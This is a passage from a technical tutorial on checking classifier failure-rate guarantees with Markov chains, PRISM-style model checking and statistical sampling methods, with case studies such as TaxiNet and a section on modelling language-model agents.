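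4. Add up the failure rates. If a decision in state $s$ fails with probability $r(s)$, the long-run failure rate from the initial state $s_0$ is

$$\sum_B x_B(s_0)\;\sum_{s\in B}\pi_B(s)\,r(s).$$

The inner sum is the failure rate of a single closed class. Almost every run that enters a class has that rate, so customers can have different rates only if the chain has more than one closed class. The outer sum averages these rates over all customers, grouped by the class their runs enter.

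The chain for the vendor whose installations sometimes go permanently wrong has two closed classes. A new filter starts in a setup state. After each message, a technician completes the setup correctly with probability 0.009, completes it wrongly with probability 0.001, and otherwise continues the setup. The probability $x$ of a bad installation satisfies $x = 0.99x + 0.001$, so $x = 0.1$. The outer sum is then 0.95%, as before. Errors during setup don't affect the long-run rate, because setup ends after 100 messages on average. The probability that a customer's own run meets the 1% promise is the sum of $x_B(s_0)$ over the classes whose own rate is at most 1%, which is again 90%.

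In a finite chain with fixed probabilities, the share of decisions that fail converges with probability 1, even if the failure probability of the $n$-th decision does not converge. For example, if a system alternates between a perfect classifier and one that fails 2% of the time, that probability switches between 0 and 2% forever, but the share of failures converges to 1%.

### The filter's rate

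In the running example each regime can reach the other, so there is one closed class. The regime moves from ordinary to hard with probability 0.001 and back with probability 0.01. In the long run, the switches in both directions have to balance:

$$0.001\,\pi_{\text{ordinary}} = 0.01\,\pi_{\text{hard}}, \qquad \pi_{\text{ordinary}}+\pi_{\text{hard}}=1.$$

The filter therefore spends 10/11 of its time in the ordinary regime and 1/11 in the hard one. Its long-run failure rate is

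$$\tfrac{10}{11}\times 0.5\% + \tfrac{1}{11}\times 5\% = \tfrac{1}{110} \approx 0.909\%.$$

The 1% guarantee holds, and it holds with probability 1 because the chain has only one recurrent class. The two terms are equal, so half of all failures happen in the hard regime. The expected error rate over the first 1,000 messages is about 0.87%, slightly lower than the long-run rate, because the filter starts in the ordinary regime.

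In PRISM's language, the four-state version of the model looks like this:

```
dtmc

module filter
  hard  : bool init false;
  wrong : bool init false;

  [] !hard -> 0.999*0.995 : (hard'=false) & (wrong'=false)
            + 0.999*0.005 : (hard'=false) & (wrong'=true)
            + 0.001*0.95  : (hard'=true)  & (wrong'=false)
            + 0.001*0.05  : (hard'=true)  & (wrong'=true);

  [] hard  -> 0.99*0.95   : (hard'=true)  & (wrong'=false)
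            + 0.99*0.05   : (hard'=true)  & (wrong'=true)
            + 0.01*0.995  : (hard'=false) & (wrong'=false)
            + 0.01*0.005  : (hard'=false) & (wrong'=true);
endmodule

label "fail" = wrong;
```

The keyword `dtmc` stands for discrete-time Markov chain. Each command gives the joint probabilities of the next regime and outcome. The initial state counts as one correct decision, which does not affect the long-run rate. The query `S<=0.01 [ "fail" ]` is true, and `S=? [ "fail" ]` returns the rate, about 0.00909.

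Using rewards halves the size of the model. If each regime's reward is its failure probability (0.005 and 0.05), the variable `wrong` is unnecessary and `R=? [ S ]` returns the same 0.00909. The *Reward-based properties* page of the PRISM manual uses long-run average power consumption as its example of a steady-state reward.

### From a confusion matrix to a Markov chain

A confusion matrix is a table that shows, for each true class, how often a classifier gave each label. Suppose a message filter passes 200 of 1,000 harmful test messages and blocks 30 of 10,000 harmless ones. Dividing each count by the total for its true class gives the error probabilities of the label-shift example, 20% for harmful messages and 0.3% for harmless ones. These probabilities don't depend on the proportion of harmful messages in the test set, so the rest of the model has to specify the proportion in deployment.

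If the filter's decisions don't affect later messages, the overall error rate is a weighted average of the two error rates. A Markov chain is more useful when a classifier's decisions affect its later inputs. In a vehicle, for example, a wrong label leads to a wrong movement, which changes the next image.

*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) gives an algorithm for building such a chain. For each state of the vehicle and each label the classifier might give, the algorithm looks up the state the controller would move the vehicle to. It then adds the probability of that label, taken from the confusion matrix, to the probability of the transition to that state. A model checker such as Storm, which is similar to PRISM, can then evaluate temporal-logic formulas on the resulting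 chain.

In the paper's example, a car drives along a road of 65 cells and must stop in cell 56 if and only if a pedestrian is standing beside cell 57. The classifier recognises a pedestrian with probability 10/15, reports some other object with probability 2/15 and reports nothing with probability 3/15. A car that starts at the top speed of 10 has to slow down at every step to stop in time. The controller also slows down for objects, though not to a complete stop, so the car needs nine labels of "pedestrian" or "object" followed by one of "pedestrian". The car therefore stops correctly with probability $(12/15)^9 \times 10/15$, or about 9% (the paper misplaces the decimal point and prints 0.895), even though the classifier recognises a pedestrian two times out of three.

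Badithela and colleagues also varied precision and recall. Higher recall with lower precision made the car more likely to stop for pedestrians, but also to stop when there were none. No setting was best for all requirements, which is a reason to check the guarantee for the whole system as well as the classifier's score.

### The TaxiNet case study

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, applied the method to a real network. TaxiNet is part of an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. From a camera image it estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and the angle of its heading. They divided the distances into five ranges and the angles into three, and ran the network on 11,108 images with known positions. For the heading, the results were:

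| True heading | Images | Network reports straight | Reports left | Reports right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

A PRISM model used these percentages, and similar ones for the distance, in place of the camera and the 24-layer network. It described the controller and the aircraft's movements with simple rules. The model's size depends on the number of output classes, not the size of the network, and PRISM analysed 30 steps in less than 0.1 seconds.

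The formulas expressed the probability that the aircraft ever moves more than 8 metres from the centre line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it, which is different from a long-run failure rate. In the published model, the aircraft never recovers from such an error, and an error is reachable from every other state. The error states are therefore the only closed classes, and a run with no step limit would end in error with probability 1. An informative long-run rate would require a model of recovery, such as a pilot who steers the aircraft back to the line.

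Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a guard that rejects an image if the network's internal activity resembles a pattern linked to earlier mistakes. The guard accepted 82.1% of the images, and on those, heading accuracy rose from 70% to 76%. It also lowered the computed probability of an error.

### Uncertain probabilities

A confusion matrix comes from a finite test set, so its entries are estimates. In the running example, the failure rate is 0.5% + 4.5% × $\pi_{\text{hard}}$, which exceeds 1% when the hard regime takes up more than 1/9 of the time. An analyst who watched 27,500 messages would see about 25 hard stretches totaling 2,500 messages. These give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.0065 to 0.0147 for the probability of leaving the hard regime. Even if every other number were known exactly, the long-run failure rate could be anywhere from 0.79% to 1.10%, so the analyst could not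 tell whether the promise holds.

A model checker can calculate with intervals instead of single numbers. Păsăreanu and colleagues tried this with FACT, but could not analyze more than four steps within two hours. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, let each transition probability take any value in an interval and used PRISM to calculate the lowest and highest probability of safety. They tested this on an automatic braking system whose object detector, YOLO11, looks for an obstacle ahead.

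First they divided the distance to the obstacle into bins and calculated a confidence interval for the detection probability in each. With 20 bins, each interval needs a confidence level of 99.75% to give 95% confidence that all of them are correct. They then widened every interval because the detection probability also changes within a bin.

In a driving simulator, the car crashed in 330 of 500 runs. A model built from point estimates never gave a range that contained the true probability of safety, whatever the width of the bins. The model with widened intervals always gave one that did, though its ranges were very broad when the bins were wide. A remaining weakness is that the confidence intervals treat the images in a bin as independent. The detection data were 181,000 images from 500 simulated drives, about 362 from each, and neighbouring images from one drive surely carry less information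 than independent images would.

### Measuring the mix of inputs during operation

The weights in the calculation can also come from live inputs. *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues, 2025) uses a tree of events instead of a Markov chain. The tree branches first on whether an input resembles the training data, then on whether the network classifies it correctly. Multiplying along the branches gives the expected accuracy, or the expected cost if each outcome has a price.

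A detector estimates the share of unusual inputs, and a formula corrects for the detector's own mistakes. If it flags a share $t$ of all inputs, catches a share $a$ of the unusual ones and correctly leaves alone a share $b$ of the others, the estimated share of unusual inputs is

$$\frac{t-(1-b)}{a+b-1}.$$

Suppose a detector for the running example flags 90% of messages in the hard regime and 5% in the ordinary one. It will flag 12.7% of all messages. Using 12.7% as the share of hard messages would give a failure rate of 1.07% and wrongly suggest that the promise was broken. The correction gives the right share, (0.127 − 0.05)/0.85 = 9.1%, and therefore the right failure rate, 0.909%.

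Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues tested the method on five image collections by mixing familiar and unfamiliar images in different proportions. On one collection of wildlife-camera images, accuracy was 91% on familiar images and 31% on unfamiliar ones. When unfamiliar images were common, the method predicted accuracy far better than the usual test score did, often with a tenth of the error or less. But its predictions were typically off by 1 to 10 percentage points, which is too coarse to check a guaranteed error rate of 1%. It also did worse when unfamiliar images differed among themselves. On images of intestinal polyps, accuracy was above 70% on two outside collections and 33% on a third, so a single accuracy figure for unfamiliar images cannot represent all three.

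### Language-model agents

Researchers have since built similar models of language-model agents, programs in which a language model plans a task, calls other software and reacts to the results. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), the states of such a model can record the task, the agent's memory and its past tool calls, with labels such as "budget exceeded". In *ProbGuard* (2025), experts choose the conditions that define the states. In one example, when a household agent is in the kitchen with the stove off, the probability that the stove is on after its next step is 31/184, or about 17%.

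Other work includes the language model itself in the Markov chain. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a language model to choose the action in each state of a Markov decision process. Once these choices are fixed, the process becomes a Markov chain that Storm can check. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) treats text generation as a Markov chain. If the state is the entire text so far, the next word depends only on the state, but the number of states grows very quickly with the length of the text.

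*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, a method that learns a chain from records of an agent's past runs. It groups similar steps into states, counts the transitions between them, and models each run as ending in success or failure. Because each run ends, a single run has no long-run failure rate. But if the agent starts a new task whenever one ends, and each task follows the same chain, the long-run share of failed tasks equals the probability that one task fails.

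TraceToChain adds 1 to every count so that no transition has an estimated probability of zero, which strongly affects the estimates for rare failures. With five intermediate states, a state that the agent visited 100 times without failure gets a failure probability of 1/107, or 0.93%. The adjustment alone brings the estimate close to a 1% limit, so checking that limit requires far more data or a smaller adjustment.

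### Different inputs in one state

All these models assume that the probability of an error depends only on the model's state. Păsăreanu and colleagues state two related conditions, that the test images are independent samples and that the distribution of inputs stays fixed. The first way to violate the assumption is to pool inputs that differ in difficulty.

Suppose an analyst of the running example didn't know about the regimes and put all messages into one state. The computed failure rate would then equal the failure rate on the test set. Test messages from a single ordinary stretch would give 0.5%, and a test set with equal numbers from both regimes would give 2.75%. Only a test set with ten ordinary messages for every hard one would give the correct 0.909%. Even then, the model would be wrong about shorter periods. It would always predict 0.9 failures in the next 100 messages, but the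 expected number is 3.4 when the hard regime has just begun.

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, found a large effect of this kind in TaxiNet. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. They then calculated the probability of an error within 40 steps for the worst starting position among those where the aircraft is centred and pointing straight with probability at least 0.9.

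| Lighting | Error probability |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright for 20 steps, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark for 20 steps, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Pooled images | 30.7% |

The pooled figure describes a taxiway where the light changes at random from one step to the next. It is ten times too high for an aircraft in daylight and little more than half the correct value for one in the dark. Watson and colleagues therefore recommend a separate confusion matrix for each condition. This requires knowing the relevant conditions in advance and collecting data for each.

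### Errors that persist

The second violation occurs when errors carry over from one decision to the next. This persistence alone need not change the long-run share of wrong decisions, as in the earlier example of a filter that fails 100 times in a row. But the computed rate is wrong when a failure event depends on several decisions together.

Suppose a filter checks each message on sending and again on delivery, and a harmful message gets through only if both checks miss it. If each check misses 20% of harmful messages and the model treats the two results as independent, 4% get through. If the second check always misses the same messages as the first, 20% get through.

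TaxiNet's guard has the same problem on a larger scale. When the guard rejects an image, the system takes another, and the system gives up after ten rejections in a row. In the model, the ten attempts are independent and each has a 0.179 chance of rejection, so the probability of giving up at any one step is $0.179^{10}$, or about 3 in 100 million. But if a dirty lens causes a rejection, the next nine images will probably be rejected too, and the true probability could be as high as 17.9%.

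Assuming independence can also make a system look worse than it is. In the pedestrian example, the car stops correctly with probability 9% if the classifier's errors are independent from step to step. If the classifier instead keeps its first label throughout, the car stops correctly with probability 67%, the probability that this label is "pedestrian". Underestimating risk is more dangerous, and *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) warns that methods that assume independence can do so severely when an agent uses several tools in succession.

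The usual fix is to add the cause of the persistence to the state, as the running example does with its regimes. Counting pairs of adjacent failures in a log can help determine whether this is necessary. In a million decisions by the filter, the expected number of pairs is about 83 if failures occur independently at the overall rate of 0.909%, and about 248 with the two regimes.

TraceToChain includes a more general test. It compares a chain in which the next state depends only on the current state with one in which the next state also depends on the previous state, and accepts the simpler chain only if the extra memory doesn't improve the fit enough to justify the additional parameters. A second test compares the predicted and observed numbers of steps to success. In 15 sets of simulated runs that depended on the two latest states, the first test rejected the simpler chain every time, while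 the second detected nothing. A model can therefore predict the number of steps to success correctly and still be wrong about how one step depends on another. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* reports these tests only on synthetic runs, so it is still unknown how often the records of real agents would pass.

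## Testing a bound with independent runs

In ordinary statistical model checking, every run starts from the same point and stops after a fixed number of decisions. The share of runs that satisfy the formula is an estimate of the probability that any one run satisfies it.

Younes and Simmons (2002), in *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*, used such scores to test whether the probability is above or below a threshold. Hérault, Lassaigne and colleagues (2004), in *Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking*, used them to estimate the probability to a chosen precision. A run must end before it can be scored, so Younes and Simmons left the steady-state operator S out of their logic. According to its manual, PRISM likewise supports sampling only for P and R formulas.

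The promise "with probability at least 95%, at most 10 of the first 1,000 decisions fail" suits this method. For the running example, the true probability is only about 72%, because a hard stretch of average length adds about five failures to the five expected anyway. The promise is therefore false, even though the filter's long-run failure rate is below 1%. A small sample is enough to show that the promise is false. If 29 of 40 runs satisfied the formula, a 95% confidence interval would extend from about 56% to 85%.

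The runs must be independent, but decisions within a run can depend on each other because each run of 1,000 decisions contributes a single score. Failures can therefore come in bursts, and the regime can change partway through a run.

Sampling is most useful for very large models. Hérault and colleagues compared their program, APMC, with PRISM on a standard puzzle in which philosophers around a table share forks. With three philosophers, PRISM took 0.4 seconds and APMC took 35 seconds. With 25, the model had about $10^{24}$ states, and PRISM took 41 minutes while APMC took 9. PRISM ran out of memory at 30 philosophers, but APMC could handle 100.

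### How many runs an estimate needs

Suppose that $k$ scores $X_1,\ldots,X_k$ are independent and that each is 1 with the same unknown probability $p$. Their average $\hat p$ is the estimate. Okamoto proved in 1959 that large errors in this estimate are exponentially unlikely. One can derive his bound in three steps, for any $s>0$:

$$\Pr(\hat p-p\geq\varepsilon)\ \leq\ e^{-sk\varepsilon}\,E\Bigl[e^{s\sum_i (X_i-p)}\Bigr]\ =\ e^{-sk\varepsilon}\prod_{i=1}^{k}E\bigl[e^{s(X_i-p)}\bigr]\ \leq\ e^{-sk\varepsilon+ks^2/8}.$$

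The first step is Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can far exceed its average. The second step uses independence, which allows us to multiply the expectations. The third uses a lemma of Hoeffding's about quantities confined to an interval of length 1. The right-hand side is smallest at $s=4\varepsilon$, where it equals $e^{-2k\varepsilon^2}$. Underestimates obey the same bound. If the total chance of error may be at most $\delta$, each direction gets $\delta/2$, and the required sample size is

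$$k\ \geq\ \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For 95% confidence and a half-width of 0.01, this gives 3.689/0.0002, or 18,445 runs. Greater confidence requires relatively few extra runs, because $\delta$ appears only inside a logarithm. Hérault and colleagues allowed an error probability of one in ten billion, which requires 6.4 times as many runs as 5%. (They also used a looser version of the bound, which requires eight times as many runs as Okamoto's.) Greater precision increases the number of runs much faster, because halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples it.

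The formula applies to the 1% promise itself if each run is a single decision and a failure scores 1. For now, we assume that the analyst draws these decisions at random from a very long record, so that in the running example they fail independently with probability 0.909%. (Restarting the filter before every decision would give the wrong rate, 0.5%, because the filter always starts in the ordinary regime.) A half-width of 0.01 is useless here, since an estimate of 0.9% would be compatible with any rate from 0 to 1.9%. A half-width of 0.001 is more informative but requires about 1.84 million labelled decisions.

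The Clopper-Pearson interval needs fewer decisions. The number of failures among $k$ independent decisions with the same failure probability has a binomial distribution, which this method uses directly. If $m$ decisions failed, the upper limit is the failure probability at which $m$ or fewer failures would occur with probability $\delta/2$. The lower limit is the failure probability at which $m$ or more would occur with probability $\delta/2$. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) proved in *What Are the Odds?* that the interval is widest when exactly half of the decisions fail, so a sample size chosen for that case is always sufficient.

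| Half-width at 95% confidence | Okamoto | Clopper-Pearson, worst case | Clopper-Pearson, if about 1% of decisions fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 9,701 | about 500 |
| 0.001 | about 1,844,000 | about 961,000 | about 39,000 |

An analyst can't rely on the large savings in the last column before knowing that failures are rare. Budde and colleagues describe a solution in which the analyst allocates part of the permitted error probability to a pilot sample and uses its result to plan the main sample. Suppose that 91 of 10,000 pilot decisions fail. The failure rate is then below about 1.2% at 99% confidence. With the remaining 4% of error probability, a main sample of roughly 50,000 decisions gives a half-width of 0.001.

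If the failure rate were 1% or more, the probability of $n$ correct independent decisions in a row would be at most $0.99^n$. This maximum first falls below 5% at $n=299$, so 299 independent decisions without an error support a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence. Okamoto's bound would require 14,979 error-free decisions for the same conclusion. The figure of 299 is for a one-sided limit, but a two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval requires 368 because it allows only a 2.5% chance of wrongly concluding that the rate is below 1%.

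However, a good filter will usually fail this test. The running example satisfies the bound but has only a 6.5% chance of getting all 299 independent decisions right. Even a filter with a failure rate of 0.5% passes only 22% of the time. A test that gives the running example a 95% chance of passing, and a filter with a 1% failure rate a 5% chance, needs about 124,000 decisions and must allow a limited number of failures instead of none.

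With longer runs, an analyst can test several bounds at once. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, used the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the error in a whole estimated distribution at a single confidence level. It requires the same number of runs as Okamoto's bound. After 18,445 runs of 1,000 decisions each, an analyst could estimate the probability of "at most $c$ failures" to within one percentage point for every $c$ at once. A vendor could then choose the number of failures to promise after seeing the results, instead of before, as an ordinary interval for a single $c$ requires.

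### Wald's sequential test

A customer can check whether the promise holds without estimating the failure rate precisely. Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, compares two candidate failure rates and stops as soon as the evidence for one of them is strong enough. Younes and Simmons adopted it because it needs few samples on average.

Here the two rates are 0.8% and 1.2%, on either side of the promised 1%. The analyst wants at most a 5% chance of rejecting a filter whose failure rate is 0.8% or lower, and at most a 5% chance of accepting one whose rate is 1.2% or higher. The range in between is the indifference region, where the analyst is content with either verdict. The test needs such a region because filters with failure rates of 0.9999% and 1.0001% produce almost identical data, and no test of reasonable length can reliably tell them apart.

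The test keeps a score, which starts at 0. After each decision, the analyst adds the logarithm of the outcome's probability at a failure rate of 1.2% divided by its probability at 0.8%:

- A failure adds $\ln(0.012/0.008)$, or 0.4055.
- A correct decision adds $\ln(0.988/0.992)$, or −0.00404.

The test ends with "promise broken" when the score reaches $\ln(0.95/0.05)=2.944$ and with "promise kept" when it reaches −2.944. One failure moves the score about as far as 100 correct decisions move it the other way. The quickest way to reach "promise kept" is 729 correct decisions in a row, and the quickest way to reach "promise broken" is eight failures in a row.

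The average length of the test is the average final score divided by the average change per decision. At a true rate of 0.8%, the average change is 0.008 × 0.4055 − 0.992 × 0.00404, or about −0.000764. The test ends near −2.944 with probability 95% and near 2.944 with probability 5%, so the average final score is about −2.65. Dividing gives 3,467 decisions. The true average is slightly higher, about 3,500, because a failure can carry the score past the upper limit.

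| True failure rate | Average number of decisions | Chance of "promise broken" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | about 1,500 | under 0.1% |
| 0.8% | about 3,500 | just under 5% |
| 0.909% (running example) | about 5,000 | about 22% |
| 1% | about 5,500 | about 54% |
| 1.2% | about 3,200 | about 95% |

A test with a fixed sample size and the same error probabilities needs about 6,650 decisions and accepts the filter if at most 65 fail. The sequential test takes about half as many when the true rate is 0.8%. However, nobody can predict its sample size, a drawback that Hérault and colleagues note in the method of Younes and Simmons. The test ends with probability 1, but a particular test can last much longer than average.

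The running example's failure rate of 0.909% lies inside the indifference region, so the 5% guarantee doesn't apply. The test rejects this filter more than one time in five, even though its failure rate is below the promised limit of 1%. The region can also favour the vendor, because a filter with a failure rate of 1.1% exceeds the limit but still has a fair chance of acceptance. A strict customer would set the upper end of the region at exactly 1%. With the lower end at 0.909%, the test would then need about 62,000 decisions on average to accept the running example.

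The test needs very few runs when the true probability is far from the threshold. Suppose the guarantee is that, with probability at least 95%, at most 10 of the first 1,000 decisions fail. In the running example, this probability is only 72%. With an indifference region from 93% to 97%, the test would reject the guarantee after about 15 runs on average.

The stopping limits are approximations. Legay and Delahaye report Wald's proof that the two actual error probabilities never add up to more than the intended total, although one of them can be slightly too high. For the filter, each error probability is at most 0.05/0.95, or 5.3%. Legay and Delahaye print the two acceptance conditions the wrong way round, as do Younes and Simmons, so a program that followed either paper literally would accept a filter on strong evidence against it.

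Formulas with one P inside another are harder to check by sampling. To check that the failure probability of the next decision stays below 1% throughout a run, an analyst would need a separate test in every state the run visits. Each of these tests can be wrong, and the outer test must account for those errors. According to Legay and Delahaye, the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of nested tests, and the known methods work only for systems with the Markov property.

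### Stopping when the interval looks narrow

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for a sample size chosen in advance. Recalculating the interval after every decision and stopping as soon as it is narrow enough lets the data determine the sample size, so the stated confidence no longer holds. Clopper-Pearson intervals are narrowest when few decisions have failed, so this procedure tends to stop when few early decisions happen to fail.

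Suppose that the true failure rate is 1.04% and an analyst stops once the Clopper-Pearson interval is at most one percentage point wide. The analyst then stops after 368 decisions with no failures, 553 with one, or 696 with two. In all three cases, the interval lies entirely below the true rate. The probability of stopping in one of these ways is about 4.4%, whereas with a fixed sample size the interval would lie entirely below the true rate at most 2.5% of the time. Including the intervals that lie entirely above the true rate, the total error probability is about 6% instead of the nominal 5%.

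Waiting for a favourable result does more damage than waiting for a narrow interval. A filter with a failure rate of exactly 1% has just under a 5% chance of getting 299 decisions in a row right. A vendor who tested it on 20 fresh samples of that size would have a 64% chance of at least one without errors. Kueffner and colleagues note that in the extreme case, someone who keeps sampling can, with probability 1, find a moment when the estimate has fluctuated so far that a typical interval designed for a fixed sample size excludes the true value. They also found that six of seven published sampling methods for Markov decision processes reuse their full error allowance at every check, which invalidates their proofs of correctness.

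An analyst can avoid the problem by calculating a sufficient sample size in advance, using the two-step method, or using Wald's test, whose limits already account for repeated checking. Confidence sequences also work because they remain valid however often the analyst checks the results.

### What the tools do by default

In 2025, Budde and colleagues published a survey of the default methods of SMC tools. When the user fixed the number of runs, five of eight tools estimated probabilities with a sound method, one that provably achieves the stated confidence. When the user asked for a target precision, only two of ten tools, Plasma Lab and SBIP, used a sound method. Both used Okamoto's bound, which requires more samples than necessary. Most of the other eight recalculated an interval until it was narrow enough.

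Some unsound methods rely on the normal approximation, which works badly for rare failures. If 1% of decisions fail, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no failures. The estimated variance is then zero, and the interval shrinks to the single point 0. A nominal 95% interval therefore misses the true rate at least 37% of the time.

Budde and colleagues also measured how often the intervals contained the right answer. They used 44 benchmark problems about expected rewards, so the results don't carry over directly to failure probabilities. At a nominal confidence of 95%, normal intervals with a fixed sample size contained the right answer 90.8% of the time on the worst problem. Stopping once the interval was narrow enough gave 72.3% on its worst problem, and the rate was statistically significantly below 95% on 16 of the 44. Chow and Robbins proved in 1965 that the confidence of this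 stopping rule approaches the stated level as the target width shrinks to zero, but their proof doesn't guarantee that level for any particular width.

Budde and colleagues have since rebuilt MODES, the surveyed sampling tool they used for their experiments. From version 3.1.281, it uses Clopper-Pearson intervals by default and calculates the sample size for a target precision in advance. An earlier version used Wilson's interval with a continuity correction. Meggendorfer and colleagues had classed that interval as sound, but Budde and colleagues list it as unsound because its actual confidence is slightly below the stated level for probabilities near 0 or 1, where failure rates usually are.

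Two widely used tools, UPPAAL and PRISM, have kept their defaults. UPPAAL, a model checker for real-time systems, still recalculates the Clopper-Pearson interval to decide when to stop, according to its documentation page *Confidence Intervals*. Its default precision is too coarse for a 1% promise, because it can stop after 72 runs when the true probability is near zero, and 72 error-free decisions only show that the failure rate is below about 5%. PRISM's manual still gives an interval based on Student's *t* distribution as the default for estimates. The main changes listed for PRISM 4.11, released on 9 October 2026, include none to statistical model checking.

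PRISM users can choose a better method with `-simmethod apmc`, which selects Okamoto's bound, or `-simmethod sprt`, which selects Wald's test. Wald's test is already the command-line default for formulas with a threshold.

### Where independence and a fixed distribution enter

The four calculations use the two assumptions differently. In the table, $p_i$ is the failure probability of decision $i$.

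| Calculation | Where independence enters | Where a fixed distribution enters |
|---|---|---|
| Okamoto's bound | The expectation of a product becomes a product of expectations | Not needed if the target is the average of the $p_i$ |
| Clopper-Pearson interval | The binomial formula multiplies the probabilities of the outcomes | The binomial formula uses the same $p$ for every decision |
| 299 error-free decisions | The probability of no failure is the product of the $1-p_i$ | Not needed if the target is the average of the $p_i$ |
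| Wald's test | The score adds up one logarithm per decision | Every step compares the same two failure rates |

Hoeffding's more general version of Okamoto's bound allows each decision to have its own failure probability. The lemma in the third step of the derivation applies to each decision separately, so replacing $p$ by $p_i$ changes nothing else. The interval then covers the average failure probability of the sampled decisions. The result for error-free samples also still holds. If the average of the $p_i$ is 1%, the probability of an error-free sample, which is the product of the $1-p_i$, is largest when the $p_i$ are all equal, so unequal probabilities make such a sample less likely.

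Such an average describes only the sampled decisions. Extending the result to later decisions requires an assumption that connects the past with the future, such as a fixed distribution, whichever formula one uses.

None of the four calculations is valid if the decisions aren't independent. In a worse version of the running example, the hard regime begins twice as often, and the long-run failure rate is 1.25%, which breaks the promise. If failures were independent at that rate, the filter would get 299 decisions right with probability 2.3%. But 299 consecutive messages from live traffic often fall entirely within an ordinary stretch, so the filter passes with probability 12%, more than twice the 5% that the test is supposed to allow.

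Simulated runs are independent if each one uses fresh random numbers and nothing carries over from one to the next. For a deployed filter, the analyst can get independent samples by drawing decisions at random from a log, with replacement. The probability that a drawn decision is a failure then always equals the share of failures in the whole log, even if those failures came in bursts. All four calculations are valid for that share, so a log of one month's messages supports conclusions about that month's failure rate only.

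## Extending sampling to the long run

Suppose the filter in the running example also has a one-in-a-million chance, after each message, of breaking permanently and then failing on 5% of messages. It is certain to break eventually, so its long-run failure rate is 5%. But in simulated runs of 10,000 messages, only about one run in a hundred contains a breakdown, and the average failure rate is about 0.93%. Simulating more runs of that length only narrows the estimate around 0.93%. Longer runs would expose this flaw, but they could still miss a breakdown with a one-in-a-billion chance per message.

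Every sampled run has to stop, and a transition that it hasn't yet taken can change the limit completely. An analyst therefore needs some knowledge of the chain beyond the runs themselves. Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015), in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties*, sort the known methods by what they require:

| Knowledge | What it provides | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
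| Which transitions are possible | The closed classes, without sampling | The analyst has to search the whole state space |
| The number of states and the smallest transition probability | A sufficient run length, fixed in advance | The length grows exponentially with the number of states |
| The second-largest eigenvalue | The speed at which the chain forgets its starting state | Computing it is as hard as the original problem |
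| The smallest transition probability alone | A way to recognise a closed class from repeated visits | Somebody has to know this probability |

One can calculate the second-largest eigenvalue from the table of transition probabilities. In the running example it is 1 − 0.001 − 0.01 = 0.989, so the influence of the starting regime shrinks by 1.1% with every message and is almost gone after 1,000 messages.

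Fixing run lengths in advance is rarely practical. If the smallest transition probability is 0.001, the bound Daca and colleagues cite is on the order of $1000^{|S|}$ for $|S|$ states, which is a million for two states and $10^{30}$ for ten. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019) note in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* that an earlier algorithm with PAC guarantees would have to simulate a 12-state chain for longer than the age of the universe before updating any estimate.

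### Recognising a closed class from one run

Daca and colleagues' algorithm needs only a lower bound on the smallest transition probability, $p_{\min}$. It follows a run and records each state and transition. If the run keeps circling within a set of states and no recorded transition leaves that set, the set is a candidate for a closed class.

The candidate may have an exit that the run hasn't taken yet. But any exit has a probability of at least $p_{\min}$, so the chance of missing it on $k$ visits to the state it leaves from is at most $(1-p_{\min})^k$. If $p_{\min}$ is 0.01, 500 visits to each state in the candidate bring this chance below 1%.

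A long run can produce many false candidates, so the algorithm demands more evidence for each new one. If the total chance of error may be at most $\delta$, the $i$-th candidate needs

$$k_i=\frac{i+\log_2(1/\delta)}{-\log_2(1-p_{\min})}$$

visits to each of its states, counted from the moment it became a candidate. A false $i$-th candidate then passes with probability at most $\delta/2^i$. These probabilities add up to at most $\delta$, however many candidates there are.

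The algorithm has to recognise a state when the run returns to it, so for the running example we assume that the analyst can see the regime of every message. We also assume that the analyst knows both regimes' failure rates, leaving only the switching probabilities unknown. The smallest of these is 0.001. The total error probability is 5%, and the algorithm allocates half of it to detecting the closed class.

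The first candidate is the ordinary regime, which needs about 4,400 visits to pass as a closed class. A hard stretch usually begins long before that, and the hard regime becomes the second candidate. When the run returns to the ordinary regime, the two regimes together become the third candidate, which needs about 5,800 visits to each regime. Only one message in eleven is hard, so this takes about 63,000 messages. In 1.25% of runs, the first ordinary stretch is long enough for the ordinary regime to pass, and an analyst who stopped there would report a long-run failure rate of 0.5%.

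### Why the precision bound is so large

Once the run is in a closed class $C$, the algorithm estimates each transition probability from how often the run took that transition. Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of each estimate to some $\xi$, with a stated confidence. The algorithm then calculates the long-run average exactly, as if the estimated chain were the true one. This literature calls the average the mean payoff. For rewards between 0 and 1, its error is at most

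$$\zeta=\Bigl(1+\frac{\xi}{p_{\min}}\Bigr)^{2|C|}-1,$$

where $|C|$ is the number of states in the class.

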